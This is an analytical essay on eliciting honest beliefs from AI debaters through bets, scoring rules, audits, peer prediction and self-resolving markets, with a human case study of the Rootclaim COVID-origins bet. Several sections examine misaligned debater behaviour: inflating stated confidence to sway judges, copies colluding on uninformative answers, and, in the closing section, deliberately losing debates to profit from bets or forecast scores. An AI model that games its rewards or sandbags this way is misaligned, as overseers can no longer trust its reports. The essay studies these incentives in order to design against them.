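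Two debaters may both accept a zero-sum bet because they have different information, perhaps from reading different files. One or both may have made an error, such as failing to ask why the other was willing to bet. Both may be overconfident. If they consider the bet roughly fair, random variation in their outputs could also lead both to accept it. Or they may have another motive, such as following an instruction to defend a side.

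None of these explanations indicates which copy is right. Every even-odds bet has one winner and one loser, so if both copies accept 1,000 such bets, 1,000 of their 2,000 acceptances will be wrong. A supervisor who took each acceptance as a sign that the debater was probably right would be wrong half the time.

The supervisor could learn more by giving both copies the same files and offering the bet again. If one of them now refuses, they probably disagreed because they had different information. If both still accept, error or another motive becomes more likely.

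Training could leave the supervisor with almost none of these bets to interpret. If the copies are equally likely to be on either side, their average gain from betting against each other is zero, and with any fee they lose on average. Successful training would therefore teach them to accept fewer bets.

### A $100,000 bet between people

A public debate about the origin of COVID-19 shows how far people can depart from the theorem. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which applies Bayesian calculations to public controversies. He offered to bet $100,000 on any of its conclusions. If no future event would settle the question, judges would decide after a debate. Peter Miller, who described himself as a physics student, programmer and mountaineer, challenged Rootclaim's conclusion that the virus had leaked from a laboratory. He argued that it had passed to people from animals,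 which is called zoonosis.

Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the terms and quotes both debaters and both judges. Each side put up $100,000. The judges were Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in microbiology, and Eric Stansifer, an applied mathematician with experience in virology. The debaters paid each judge $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate lasted about 15 hours over three sessions. Each judge could choose a winner or declare a draw, and both chose Miller.

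The same $100,000 stake was a bigger risk for Miller than for Wilf. It was a large part of Miller's wealth, while Wilf had sold a company for $169 million. Miller told Alexander that he had expected about an 80% chance that a smart, unbiased judge would favour zoonosis. If the judges' votes were independent, his chance of losing both votes was 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But the judges heard the same arguments, so if one made a mistake, the other was more likely to make one too. If they had always voted together, the chance would have been 20%. Miller's main worry was that he would be too anxious to perform well.

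Miller was also more than 90% sure that the lab-leak theory was wrong, but he based his calculation on how the judges were likely to vote. He also took the bet because he thought people could easily get rich by spreading false claims, and he saw a rare chance to make money by debunking one.

An open challenge like Wilf's tends to attract whoever has prepared the most. Wilf said in his closing argument that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world. The no-trade argument implies that facing such an opponent should have made Wilf less confident. Instead, Rootclaim gave the lab-leak theory an even higher probability at the end of the debate than at the start.

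Wilf said he respected the judges but thought they had made mistakes, and he asked them to correct their written decisions before publication. In *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), he blamed the loss partly on his team's avoiding extreme probabilities, to allow for errors in its model, while Miller used very extreme ones. He argued that when the judges couldn't decide between the two sides' figures, they ended up with something like an average, which favoured Miller.

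The judges' statements don't fit this explanation well. Stansifer wrote 30,000 words about the evidence before adding a calculation, and doubted that a calculation was appropriate. Van Treuren reached the same answer through ordinary reasoning and through a calculation, and thought the calculation was no more objective than the reasoning.

At his most extreme, Miller put the odds against a lab leak at about 5 × 10²⁵ to 1. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander writes that Miller later convinced him that these numbers were "100% trolling". Miller's payment didn't depend on the accuracy of his stated probabilities, so he could exaggerate them without the penalty a proper scoring rule would have imposed.

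The two sides could study the same evidence for months and still disagree, because they interpreted it differently. Many of the earliest known cases were linked to a market in Wuhan that sold live animals. Miller said a leak from a laboratory would have had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of first appearing there. Wilf put that chance at 1 in 100 or more, and the chance under zoonosis below 3 in 100. On his figures, the market evidence could favour zoonosis by a factor of 3 at most. Milgrom and Stokey's theorem doesn't rule out a bet between people who disagree this much about what the evidence means.

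After the verdict, Wilf kept his $100,000 challenge open and offered Miller a rematch, this time in writing and with more feedback from the judges. Miller declined, though he still thought the lab-leak theory was almost certainly false.

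## Bets by a debater who is also paid to win

Even a proper scoring rule may not keep a debater honest if the judge can see the debater's report. Exaggerating may help the debater win, so it must weigh a lower score against a better chance of the prize.

### How far a debater will exaggerate

Suppose a debater argues for a claim that it believes with probability p. It earns L times the Brier reward for its report r, plus w for each unit of stated confidence, because confidence sways the judge. Its expected total is

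L[1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r²] + wr.

The derivative with respect to r is 2L(p − r) + w, which is zero at

r = p + w/(2L).

This is the debater's best report, capped at 1. With p = 0.6, w = 0.2 and L = 1, it reports 0.7. Doubling L lowers the report to 0.65. If the prize for winning is 1, a w of 0.2 means that 10 extra percentage points of stated confidence raise the chance of winning by 2 percentage points, which doesn't require a very gullible judge.

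No finite L brings the report down to 0.6, because overstating by d loses Ld² and gains wd, and the gain is larger whenever d is less than w/L. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) proves a more general result about experts who care about the decision their forecasts inform. If the decision responds to the forecasts at all, no payment scheme with a finite budget can always prevent manipulation. The unavoidable effect on the decision grows at least in proportion to the experts' outside interest divided by the budget.

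A large w can make debaters with different beliefs give the same report. If w is 0.8 and L is 1, a debater adds 0.4 to its belief, so every debater with a belief of 0.6 or more reports 1, and a reader can't tell a belief of 0.6 from one of 0.99.

A judge who uses a cutoff gives the debater a stronger incentive to misreport. Suppose the judge sides with the debater if it reports at least 0.7 and against it otherwise, and the prize is 1. With L = 1, even a debater that is certain its claim is false should report 0.7, because it loses only 0.49 in score and wins 1. To deter a debater whose belief is 0.5, L would have to be above 25.

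### What a designer would need to know

A designer who knows w and L can subtract w/(2L) from the report if the report is below 1. The designer chooses L, but w depends on the prize and on how much the debater expects its stated confidence to sway this judge on this question.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, corrects the payment instead of the report. In his example, a mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a rented banquet hall if rain is likely, and the weather forecaster gets a kickback if the mayor rents the hall. The mayor can remove the incentive to exaggerate the chance of rain by deducting the kickback from the forecaster's payment. For the debater, this means deducting wr, which makes r = p the best report again. If the designer thinks w is 0.15 when it is 0.2, the debater still overstates by 0.025. Boutilier proved that limits on the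 designer's uncertainty about the expert's interests also limit how far the expert will misreport.

The designer may not need to know w if the debaters are two copies of one model. The copy arguing for the claim reports 0.7, and the copy arguing against it has the opposite incentive and gives the claim 0.5. Their average, 0.6, is the belief they share, and the gap equals w/L. This works only if both copies hold the same belief and expect the same benefit from confidence, and neither report has hit a limit.

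The judge could also learn to subtract 0.1. The debater would still have to exaggerate, because the judge would read an honest 0.6 as 0.5. The exaggeration does no harm if the judge knows how large it is for each debater, but a debater that cares more about winning than the judge realises will still seem more confident than it is.

### Whether confidence sways judges

Rhetoric influences people who judge AI debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read a debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or an argument designed to anchor the reader on early information. These techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side accused the real culprit. The effect may be smaller in ordinary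 debates, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. None of the four techniques had a statistically significant effect by itself, and stated confidence was not one of them.

Studies that involve confident wording usually don't separate its effect from other influences on the judge. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, found that small models acting as judges sometimes preferred a forceful, emotional defence of a falsehood to a neutral explanation of the truth. They didn't test a neutral defence of the same falsehood, so the judges may have been responding to the content rather than the tone. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, had models compete to persuade a judge that an answer did or didn't contain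 a mistake. On a measure that gives extra weight to catching mistakes, debate scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better model working alone for four of six pairs of models. The debaters made overconfident claims, but they also fabricated evidence, which could have misled a judge however they phrased it.

One recent result suggests that tone may matter little to AI judges. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 models were on average 12.7 points less likely to reject a wrong answer when it came with a plain explanation, and 12.5 points less likely when the explanation was deliberately persuasive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) suggests that confident framing helps explain why models were better than paid humans at persuading people, but this effect may fade, since people followed deceptive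 models less as the questions went on. A designer would therefore have to measure w for the specific judge, by changing the stated number while keeping the argument the same.

Some multi-agent systems use the models' stated confidence to choose an answer. In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (Lin and Hooi, 2025), models shared confidence scores while working together on a question. If they still disagreed at the end, the system used the most confident model's answer. For one pair of models, accuracy on a general-knowledge test rose from 78.3% without confidence scores to as much as 83.3% with them. The models had nothing to gain from having their answer chosen, but if training rewarded them for it, they would have a strong reason to report higher confidence than each other.

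The method in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) also favours the more confident model when two disagree, but first adjusts each model's scores using questions with known answers. This adjustment could correct a constant exaggeration of 0.1, but couldn't distinguish between beliefs that were all reported as 1. It would also become inaccurate if further training changed how much the models exaggerated.

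*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that giving more weight to confident answers improves a debate if confident answers are more likely to be right. But confidence is often only weakly related to correctness, even when models aren't rewarded for it. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and correctness before any discussion was between 0.02 and 0.17, depending on the model. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that confidence rose by 10.5 points during discussions that ended in a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in those that ended in a right one. A model may therefore report inflated confidence without trying to impress the judge.

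### Visible stakes as signals

Chen, Niu and colleagues describe competitive debate as cheap talk, meaning that debaters give up nothing by sending a message. The debaters may then settle into arguments from which the judge learns nothing about the answer, though other researchers have found settings where the judge did learn from debate. A visible stake might help because a debater making a false claim expects to lose the stake more often than one making a true claim.

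Suppose a debater can publicly risk s to win b on the truth of its claim, and doing so raises its chance of winning a debate prize W by d. Staking is worthwhile if

pb − (1 − p)s + Wd > 0, or p > (s − Wd)/(s + b).

Without a prize, the threshold for the software bet, which risked 30 to win 10, was 0.75. If the debate prize is 50 and the stake raises the chance of winning it by 40 percentage points, the stake adds 20 in expected prize money (Wd), and the threshold falls to 0.25. An observer who ignored the prize would conclude that the debater's confidence was at least 0.75, when it could be as low as 0.25.

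A debater with a false claim prefers not to copy an honest debater's stake if its expected loss on the bet is larger than its expected gain in the debate:

(1 − p)s − pb > Wd.

A debater that gives its claim a probability of 0.2 expects to lose 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 10 = 22 on the bet. With a prize of 50, staking would gain it only 20 in the debate, so it doesn't stake. With a prize of 100, staking would gain it 40, so it does. At that prize, even a debater that is certain its claim is false would stake, losing 30 on the bet to gain 40 in the debate. Once every debater stakes, the judge learns nothing from a stake, but debaters may keep staking because refusing would look like an admission.

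The designer could make the bet informative again by requiring a stake above 52.5, which an honest debater with a belief of 0.9 would still accept. This assumes that the debater has that much to lose, expects the bet to be settled, and can't influence how it is settled. If the designer checks only one claim in 20, the expected loss on the original bet falls from 22 to 1.1, and a prize of 3 is enough to make copying worthwhile.

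### Betting against one's own side

Risk aversion can push a debater in the opposite direction. Suppose a debater with log utility has 100 points and believes its claim with probability 0.6, so that at even odds it would stake 20 points on the claim. Now suppose it also receives 100 points for winning the debate, and the judge always gets the answer right. Without a bet, the debater will have 200 points if the claim is true and 100 if it is false. Its best bet is now 20 points *against* the claim, which leaves it with 180 or 120. It expects to lose 4 points on this bet, but accepts that because the bet insures it against losing the debate. An observer who saw only the bet would conclude that the debater doubted its own side.

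Scored reports have the same problem. Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, proved that under any proper scoring rule, a bonus paid if an event happens lowers the probability a risk-averse person reports for that event. For example, someone with log utility, a belief of 0.6 and no other wealth would report about 0.56 under the Brier reward. With an added bonus of 1 if the event happened, they would report about 0.42.

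Their experiment, with 301 current and former students in Burkina Faso, used dice rolls with known probabilities. Participants could earn up to 4,000 CFA francs for an accurate report, and some also received a bonus of 2,000 or 8,000 francs if the event happened. The bonuses lowered the probabilities participants reported for the more likely events, and the larger bonus lowered them more, though by less than the theory predicted.

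Letting people bet as well as report can make their reports less informative. Armantier and Treich showed that over a range of beliefs, a risk-averse person should change the size of their bet as their belief changes and keep their report fixed, so you can't tell from the report where in that range their belief lies. If the bet is at even odds, the fixed report is 0.5. In the experiment, reports varied less than usual but were not constant.

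People don't always notice a chance to hedge. In *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008) had participants decide whether to cooperate in a game and guess how many others would. Those who could use their guess as insurance didn't behave differently from those who couldn't. In the published version, *Belief elicitation in experiments*, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010) concluded more cautiously that many people do hedge when the opportunity is obvious and the incentive is strong. A debate prize alongside a bet on the same claim could easily meet both conditions. A model made risk-neutral by training would have no reason to hedge, but it would still have a reason to impress the judge.

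### Hiding reports, collecting them early and paying at random

Hiding the report from the judge sets w to zero, so a risk-neutral debater does best by reporting its belief. But the debater has to trust that the report will stay hidden. If it thinks there is a one in four chance that the judge will see the report, the exaggeration in the first example falls from 0.1 to 0.025. Anyone else who can reward the debater for sounding confident, such as a supervisor choosing which model to deploy, can also give it a reason to exaggerate. Hiding the report also prevents the opponent from attacking overstated confidence, which Irving and colleagues had suggested it could do. It does not reduce hedging either, because the debater's prize still depends on the claim.

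Collecting reports before assigning sides deals with both problems. A debater that is equally likely to argue either side doesn't know whether a high report will help or hurt it, or which outcome to insure against. In the first example, a debater with a 70% chance of arguing for the claim overstates its confidence by 0.04 if the judge will later see the report. Even at 50%, the incentives cancel exactly only if each extra point of reported confidence sways the judge by the same amount. An early report also leaves out anything the debater learns from its opponent, and the method can't be used when debaters choose their own sides.

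Blanco and colleagues proposed the third remedy, which is to pay for either the report or the other task, chosen at random. The debater never receives both payments, so it can't use one to insure against losing the other. It may still move its report towards 0.5 if it is risk-averse, unless the designer also uses something like the binarised scoring rule.

Randomly choosing whether to reward a debater for its report or for arguing well doesn't stop it from exaggerating to a judge who can see the report. A coin toss halves both the expected reward for accuracy and the expected benefit from swaying the judge, so the best report in the first example is still 0.7. Rewarding the report 90% of the time would lower it to about 0.61, but then the debater would be rewarded for arguing well in only one debate in ten, and training would take longer. Experimenters have more often tried to limit hedging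 by making the payment for beliefs small, but when the judge can see the report, a smaller L increases the exaggeration.

Hiding the report from the judge works well with paying at random, because hiding it removes the debater's reason to impress the judge and random payment removes the reason to hedge. The designer can then collect the report at the end of the debate, when the debater knows the most, but the judge has to decide without seeing it.

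## Bets on the truth and bets on the judge's verdict

Hiding a debater's report from the judge removes one reason for the debater to misstate its belief, but the designer still needs an outcome to score the report against. The verdict is the easiest choice because every debate produces one. However, a report scored against the verdict is a forecast of what the judge will decide, and it can be far from the probability that the claim is true.

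### Two forecasts of the same debate

Suppose a debater thinks a claim has a 0.9 probability of being true but only a 0.3 probability of being accepted by the judge, perhaps because the evidence is technical and the opposing argument is easy to follow. If the debater's Brier reward is based on the verdict, reporting 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and reporting 0.9 earns 0.43. The debater should therefore report 0.3, its honest estimate for the verdict. If offered an even-odds bet on the verdict, it should bet against the claim despite being 90% sure that the claim is true.

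This forecast combines the debater's belief p with two expectations about the judge. Let a be the probability that the judge accepts the claim if it is true, and b the probability that the judge accepts it if it is false. Then

Probability of acceptance = pa + (1 − p)b.

This forecast equals p for every belief only if a = 1 and b = 0, meaning the judge is always right. With a fallible judge, the two forecasts match only when wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances are equally likely. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, a debater with a belief of 0.5 forecasts 0.5, but a debater with a belief of 0.9 forecasts 0.74.

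An overseer who knew a and b could work backwards from 0.74 to 0.9, but this calculation is less reliable when the judge is poor. The human judges tested by Carro and colleagues were right 57.6% of the time after a debate. If they were equally accurate about true and false statements, every possible belief would produce a forecast between about 0.42 and 0.58, so a small error in the forecast would lead to a large error in the inferred belief. The right forecast also depends on the judge. In one setting, GPT-5.2 was right after 90.4% of the debates and Claude Sonnet 4 after 78.9%.

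An overseer could ask for both forecasts. In the first example, the debater sees a 0.9 probability that the claim is true and a 0.3 probability that the judge will accept it. It must therefore see at least a 0.6 probability that the claim is true and the judge will reject it. That would be a good reason to send the question to a different judge. Matching forecasts are less informative, because a debater that answers 0.5 to both could be facing a perfect judge or one who tosses a coin.

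If the overseer overturns verdicts when the gap between the two forecasts is large, though, a debater that expects to lose has a reason to fake a gap. The verdict can also be used to score only the forecast of what the judge will decide, so scoring the forecast of the truth requires a separate way to establish the right answer.

### Choosing a side to suit the judge

Language models take the judge into account when they choose what to argue. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded the opinions of four models before letting them debate. The questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should stay on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers asked each question five times, then reworded it, and kept 145 of the 300 questions,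 those on which every model held a steady opinion. They call this measure of belief relatively weak, and it shows which side a model takes but not what probability the model assigns to it.

They then told each model to convince a judge, described a judge likely to hold the opposite opinion, and asked which side the model wanted to defend. The models often switched to the side the judge seemed to favour, but rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, switched more often in debates.

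Claude 3.5 Haiku decided the debates under instructions to be objective, and didn't play the judge described to the debaters. The debaters had given up their own side to please a judge who didn't exist, and an observer who took their choices as signs of belief would often have been wrong. A bet wouldn't have helped much either, because these questions have no agreed answer and only the verdict could have settled it.

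All four models won more often when they argued for the opinion they had given earlier. This may reflect the judge's opinions more than the debaters' sincerity. The judge picked the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, whichever models were arguing, so it probably had opinions of its own. If it shared the debaters' opinions, the debaters would have won more often on their own side even if they argued both sides equally well.

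However, when GPT-5-chat compared arguments that the same model had made for and against its own opinion, without knowing which was which, it rated the arguments against that opinion as clearer and more relevant. It also found that they generally offered more evidence and attacked the opponent more. A reader who assumed that the better-written case was the sincere one would therefore tend to misidentify the model's opinion.

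When the second debater could read the first debater's argument before replying, the judge favoured the second debater in five of the six pairings of models. A debater betting on the verdict should raise its forecast of winning when it speaks second, even though speaking second does not make it more likely to be right.

### Making the verdict follow the evidence

A good rule for choosing the winner can make the two forecasts agree, even if neither debater is sincere. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, give the example of a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have mostly gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 support the other, but the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. Two economists know every case, and each will argue for a fixed side regardless of the evidence.

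The politician has time to check four examples from each economist. Both economists can find four sound examples, so finding four doesn't distinguish them. But the economist with 32 cases can choose among 35,960 sets of four, while the one with eight can choose among only 70.

The politician can use this difference by publishing a random list of preferred sets for each economist before the debate, with each possible set having a 0.45% chance of being listed. A listed set beats an unlisted one. If both economists submit listed sets, a table of random winners, also published in advance, decides between them. The economist with more evidence will have about 162 listed sets on average and the other about 0.3, so the first can almost always find one that wins. Heckett and Conitzer prove that a rule of this kind can pick the right economist more than 99.99% of the time.

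That result assumes that the economists know which examples their opponent could use. If they don't, the politician can rank all the sets at random and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The economist with less evidence then wins only if one of their 70 sets ranks above all 35,960 of the opponent's, which has a probability of about 0.2%.

Under either rule, a bet on the verdict is almost the same as a bet on which side has more evidence. This works because the politician can check each example and the right side has many more of them. An obfuscated argument doesn't meet the first condition, since the judge can't tell whether its steps are sound. The rules may also be hard to use. The published list has to cover about 65 million possible sets for each economist. Heckett and Conitzer also prove that even deciding whether a given debate has a perfect rule is NP-complete, so no known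 method is fast in every large case.

### Auditing a random share of cases

Even if the verdict can't be trusted, the overseer may be able to establish the truth in some cases. Suppose it checks a random fraction q of the cases, multiplies the payment for accuracy by 1/q in those, and pays nothing for accuracy in the rest. With q = 0.1, the debater gets ten times its score in one case out of ten. Its average payment is the same as if the overseer had checked every case, so a risk-neutral debater still does best by reporting its belief.

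The payments become much noisier, though. For an honest debater whose belief is 0.9, the variance of the Brier reward is about 0.06 when the overseer checks every case and 8.0 when it checks one in ten. Most of the increase comes from the large reward the debater gets just for being audited. The designer can avoid this by paying 1 in every case and subtracting ten times the squared error in the audited ones. The average payment is still 0.91, but the variance falls to 0.65, about 11 times what it is when every case is checked.

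*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied audits in a system where six language models state their confidence and a coordinator selects the top two. When the models stood to gain from being selected, they raised their stated confidence by 22 percentage points on average, and 95.8% of the eligible models crossed the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the average increase to 7 points, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff.

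The proposed remedy deducts the benefit of being selected, charges each model for the loss it causes the others, and pays the accuracy score only after an audit. With a 10% audit rate, the variance of the payments was about 15 times as high as with full auditing in one task and 30 times in another. In about 53% of rounds, none of the six models was audited.

When the models could look up the expected payoff of each possible report, fewer than 1% crossed the cutoff under this scheme, compared with 75% under the Brier score alone. But because they could see the expected payoffs, the experiment doesn't show that a model would learn to be honest from individual payoffs, which are rare and noisy.

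Zhou and colleagues also require the overseer to fix the chance of an audit before seeing the reports, and to audit the candidates who weren't selected. In a debate, this means checking claims the judge rejected as well as accepted ones. Otherwise a debater that expected to lose would have little reason to report accurately.

Audits can fail if the debater can tell which cases are likely to be audited. The earlier debater, which gained from sounding confident, overstated its belief by 0.1 with a 10% chance of an audit. If it can tell that a case has only a 1% chance, accuracy matters a tenth as much to it as the designer intended, and it will report certainty. If it can tell that the chance is 50%, accuracy matters five times as much as intended, and it will overstate by only 0.02. The overseer would mostly see cases with the higher chance of an audit and conclude that the debater was nearly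 honest. If the debater had nothing to gain from misreporting, any chance of an audit would in theory be enough to make it report honestly.

The questions that most need a debate are also the hardest to audit, so a debater can easily recognise some cases where misreporting its beliefs is safe. If the overseer checks only questions that people can answer, a debater that can judge how hard a question is can tell when its report can't affect its payment.

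### Waiting for later evidence

Some claims that nobody can check today can be checked later, such as whether software will fail or an experiment will replicate. Language models can do much of the work of looking up what happened. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), a group of models settled 1,499 forecasting questions. A human forecaster checked 100 of them and found three that should have been cancelled. The models had caught one of the three. A debater that notices that a question is flawed may be betting on how a model will read it, which is again a bet on a judge.

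A long wait before a bet pays out also changes what its price shows about a debater's belief. Suppose a debater is 90% sure that a claim will be confirmed in five years, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. The debater should pay at most 0.9/1.04⁵, or about 0.74, for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is confirmed. An observer who forgot about the interest would think the debater was only 74% sure.

*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) studies this problem in markets of ten GPT-5.2 agents. In pilot runs, agents told to be cautious put most or all of their money into the alternatives and rarely traded, so the author removed them from the experiment. A market with long waits may therefore reveal little about what cautious participants believe.

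The wait is a more basic obstacle when training a debater, because developers can't hold back its reward for five years. They could use old questions whose answers are now known, but only if those answers weren't in the model's training data.

### Scoring reports against other reports

When the correct answer will never be known, a designer can score one agent's report against another's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed this method, called peer prediction, in 2005. It rewards an agent according to how well its report predicts that of a randomly chosen peer (*Theorist Toolbox*, 2026).

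In the earlier example, debaters A and B started at 0.5 on a claim, and each had a private clue that was right 70% of the time. If A's clue says the claim is true, B's clue will agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. The designer asks A what its clue said, then forecasts that B will answer "true" with probability 0.58 if A answered "true", or 0.42 if A answered "false". A receives the Brier reward for that forecast. If B is honest, A earns 0.756 on average by telling the truth and 0.731 by lying.

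Honesty gives A the highest expected score, but only by about 0.026. If the designer could check the claim itself and turned A's answer into a forecast of 0.7 or 0.3, lying would lower A's expected score by 0.16. Without that check, A has no incentive to be honest if its clue gives it no information about what B will say.

The bigger problem is that honesty is only one of the possible equilibria. If A and B both answer "true" every time, each earns 0.824, more than they would by being honest, and the designer learns nothing. Two copies of one model might do this without communicating, since they tend to have the same habits.

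Occasional audits could discourage this, but *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) argues that a designer who can run audits does better to pay a fixed amount in the unaudited cases than to use peer prediction. Agents may agree more often about something superficial, such as the length of an essay they are grading, than about its quality. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) objects that the argument assumes from the start that peer prediction cannot replace any audits, but accepts that the criticism could be very strong wherever such superficial signals exist. For language models, the familiarity or fluency of an answer could be such a signal.

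*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tested a version of peer prediction that gives less reward for empty agreement. A small model, called the expert, predicts one model's answer before and after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is how much its answer raises the log probability that the expert gives to the first model's answer. A model that always gives the same answer doesn't help the expert, so it scores zero. If all the models start with the same probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher score.

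In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy without an answer key, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Training on the ratings of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) describes an earlier method in which several models evaluate answers and are scored against each other. It improved accuracy without training, but only on factual questions.

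Peer prediction scores are a much weaker guide to whether any single answer is correct. In Qiu and colleagues' tests, their correlation with correctness was 0.19 for the best expert and −0.16 for the largest one. For averages over whole subjects, the correlation between score and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

The method also depends on how many participants are honest. When at least half of a group of four deceived a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceivers scored higher than the honest models, though the method worked better with a much smaller expert. This is a concern for debate, where one of the two debaters, and so half the participants, may always be defending a falsehood. When Qiu and colleagues compared an honest copy of a model with a deceptive one, the honest copy scored higher on between 44% and 81% of questions, depending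 on the models. Under Bayes' rule, each debater's answer improves the prediction of the other's by the same amount, so a perfectly consistent expert couldn't use these improvements to tell two debaters apart.

### Markets that settle on their last report

Hubinger's market making settles a forecast on a person's final opinion. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) settles it on the last participant's forecast instead. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last few participants get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid for how much they improved on the previous forecast, measured against the final one.

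Suppose the market stands at 0.5, a participant moves it to 0.7, and the final forecast is 0.8. The participant earns

0.8 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.17.

Moving the forecast to 0.8 would have earned about 0.19. If everyone repeats the previous forecast, nobody improves on it or earns anything, so empty agreement earns less than reporting an honest forecast.

The last participant has seen every earlier forecast, so theirs should be the best available substitute for the truth. But earlier participants can influence that final forecast. A forecast scores better when it matches a confident final forecast than when it matches an uncertain one, so participants have a reason to exaggerate and pull the final forecast towards 0 or 1. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this incentive fades as more people with new information forecast between a participant and the last one, and that honesty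 becomes an equilibrium once there are enough of them.

The number of later participants needed can be large. If each participant has a clue that is right 70% of the time, the formula requires 45 to guarantee that someone's expectation of the final forecast is within 0.01 of their own belief. If the clues are right 90% of the time, it requires 11.

Srinivasan and colleagues left practical tests to future work. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market in which traders bet on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications were taking too long, so the organisers settled the bets at the market's final prices. The market predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected real results to settle their bets, so this is weak evidence of how they would have behaved without that expectation. According to the survey, an ordinary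 market settled on its own price is a bubble, with nothing to tie the price to the facts.

The proof also assumes that participants are rational and risk-neutral, start with the same probabilities, and have clues that are independent once the truth is fixed. Copies of a single model are unlikely to meet the last condition. If 45 copies all learned the same mistake from the same training data, together they provide only one clue, and the final forecast will repeat the mistake.

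## Reward hacking by trained debaters

A trained debater's bets and reports may not show what it believes, even if every bet is settled correctly. The debater might bring about the result it bet on, coordinate with its opponent, or learn other behaviour that the designers did not intend to reward.

### Losing on purpose

Suppose the winner of a debate earns 10 points, and a debater has a 90% chance of winning if it tries. It can also bet on its own defeat at fair odds of 9 to 1. Without a bet, it expects to earn 9 points. If it stakes 2 points on losing and then argues badly enough to be sure of losing, it earns 18. The bet would wrongly suggest that the debater doubted its case.

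Let W be the prize, s the stake and b the winnings from the bet. Once the bet is in place, the debater ends up with W − s if it wins the debate and b if it loses, so it prefers to win only if

W > s + b.

At odds of 9 to 1, this limits the stake to less than 1 point. The limit applies to the total of all the debater's bets against itself, so a designer might simply ban such bets. But a ban doesn't help when the debater is scored on a forecast of the verdict, because a low forecast scores better if the debater loses, just as a bet on defeat does.

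Suppose the debater earns W for winning, plus L times the Brier reward for its forecast. If its chance of winning is q and it forecasts honestly, it expects qW + L[1 − q(1 − q)]. If it forecasts 0 and loses on purpose, it gets L. Trying to win is better when

W > L(1 − q),

so any L up to W is safe. If L is twice W, the debater does better to throw every debate it has less than an even chance of winning.

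The same limit applies when a model is scored on its confidence in its own answer, because it can always give a wrong answer on purpose. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved that giving a model 1 point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty rewards both accuracy and honest confidence. On questions that require combining several passages, a model trained this way had a gap of 0.03 between confidence and accuracy, compared with 0.37 for a model trained only to be correct. Their accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%).

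*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the penalty is too large. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the hardest questions in three datasets. The researchers had randomly removed some of the evidence from the last dataset.

| Reward | Big-Math | DeepMath | HotpotQA-Modified |
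|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 32% | 42% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier penalty | 31% | 40% | 20% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier penalty | 32% | 0% | 10% |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the penalty is doubled, a model should give up if its chance of being right is below one half. On HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy fell by more than half on the hardest questions but only from 63% to 53% on the easiest. Some models answered "Unknown" and reported a confidence of 0, which is perfectly accurate but doesn't show how likely they would have been to answer correctly if they had tried.

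On Big-Math, the doubled penalty did almost no damage, even though the model usually got the hardest questions wrong. Training therefore doesn't always teach a model to act on an incentive to fail.

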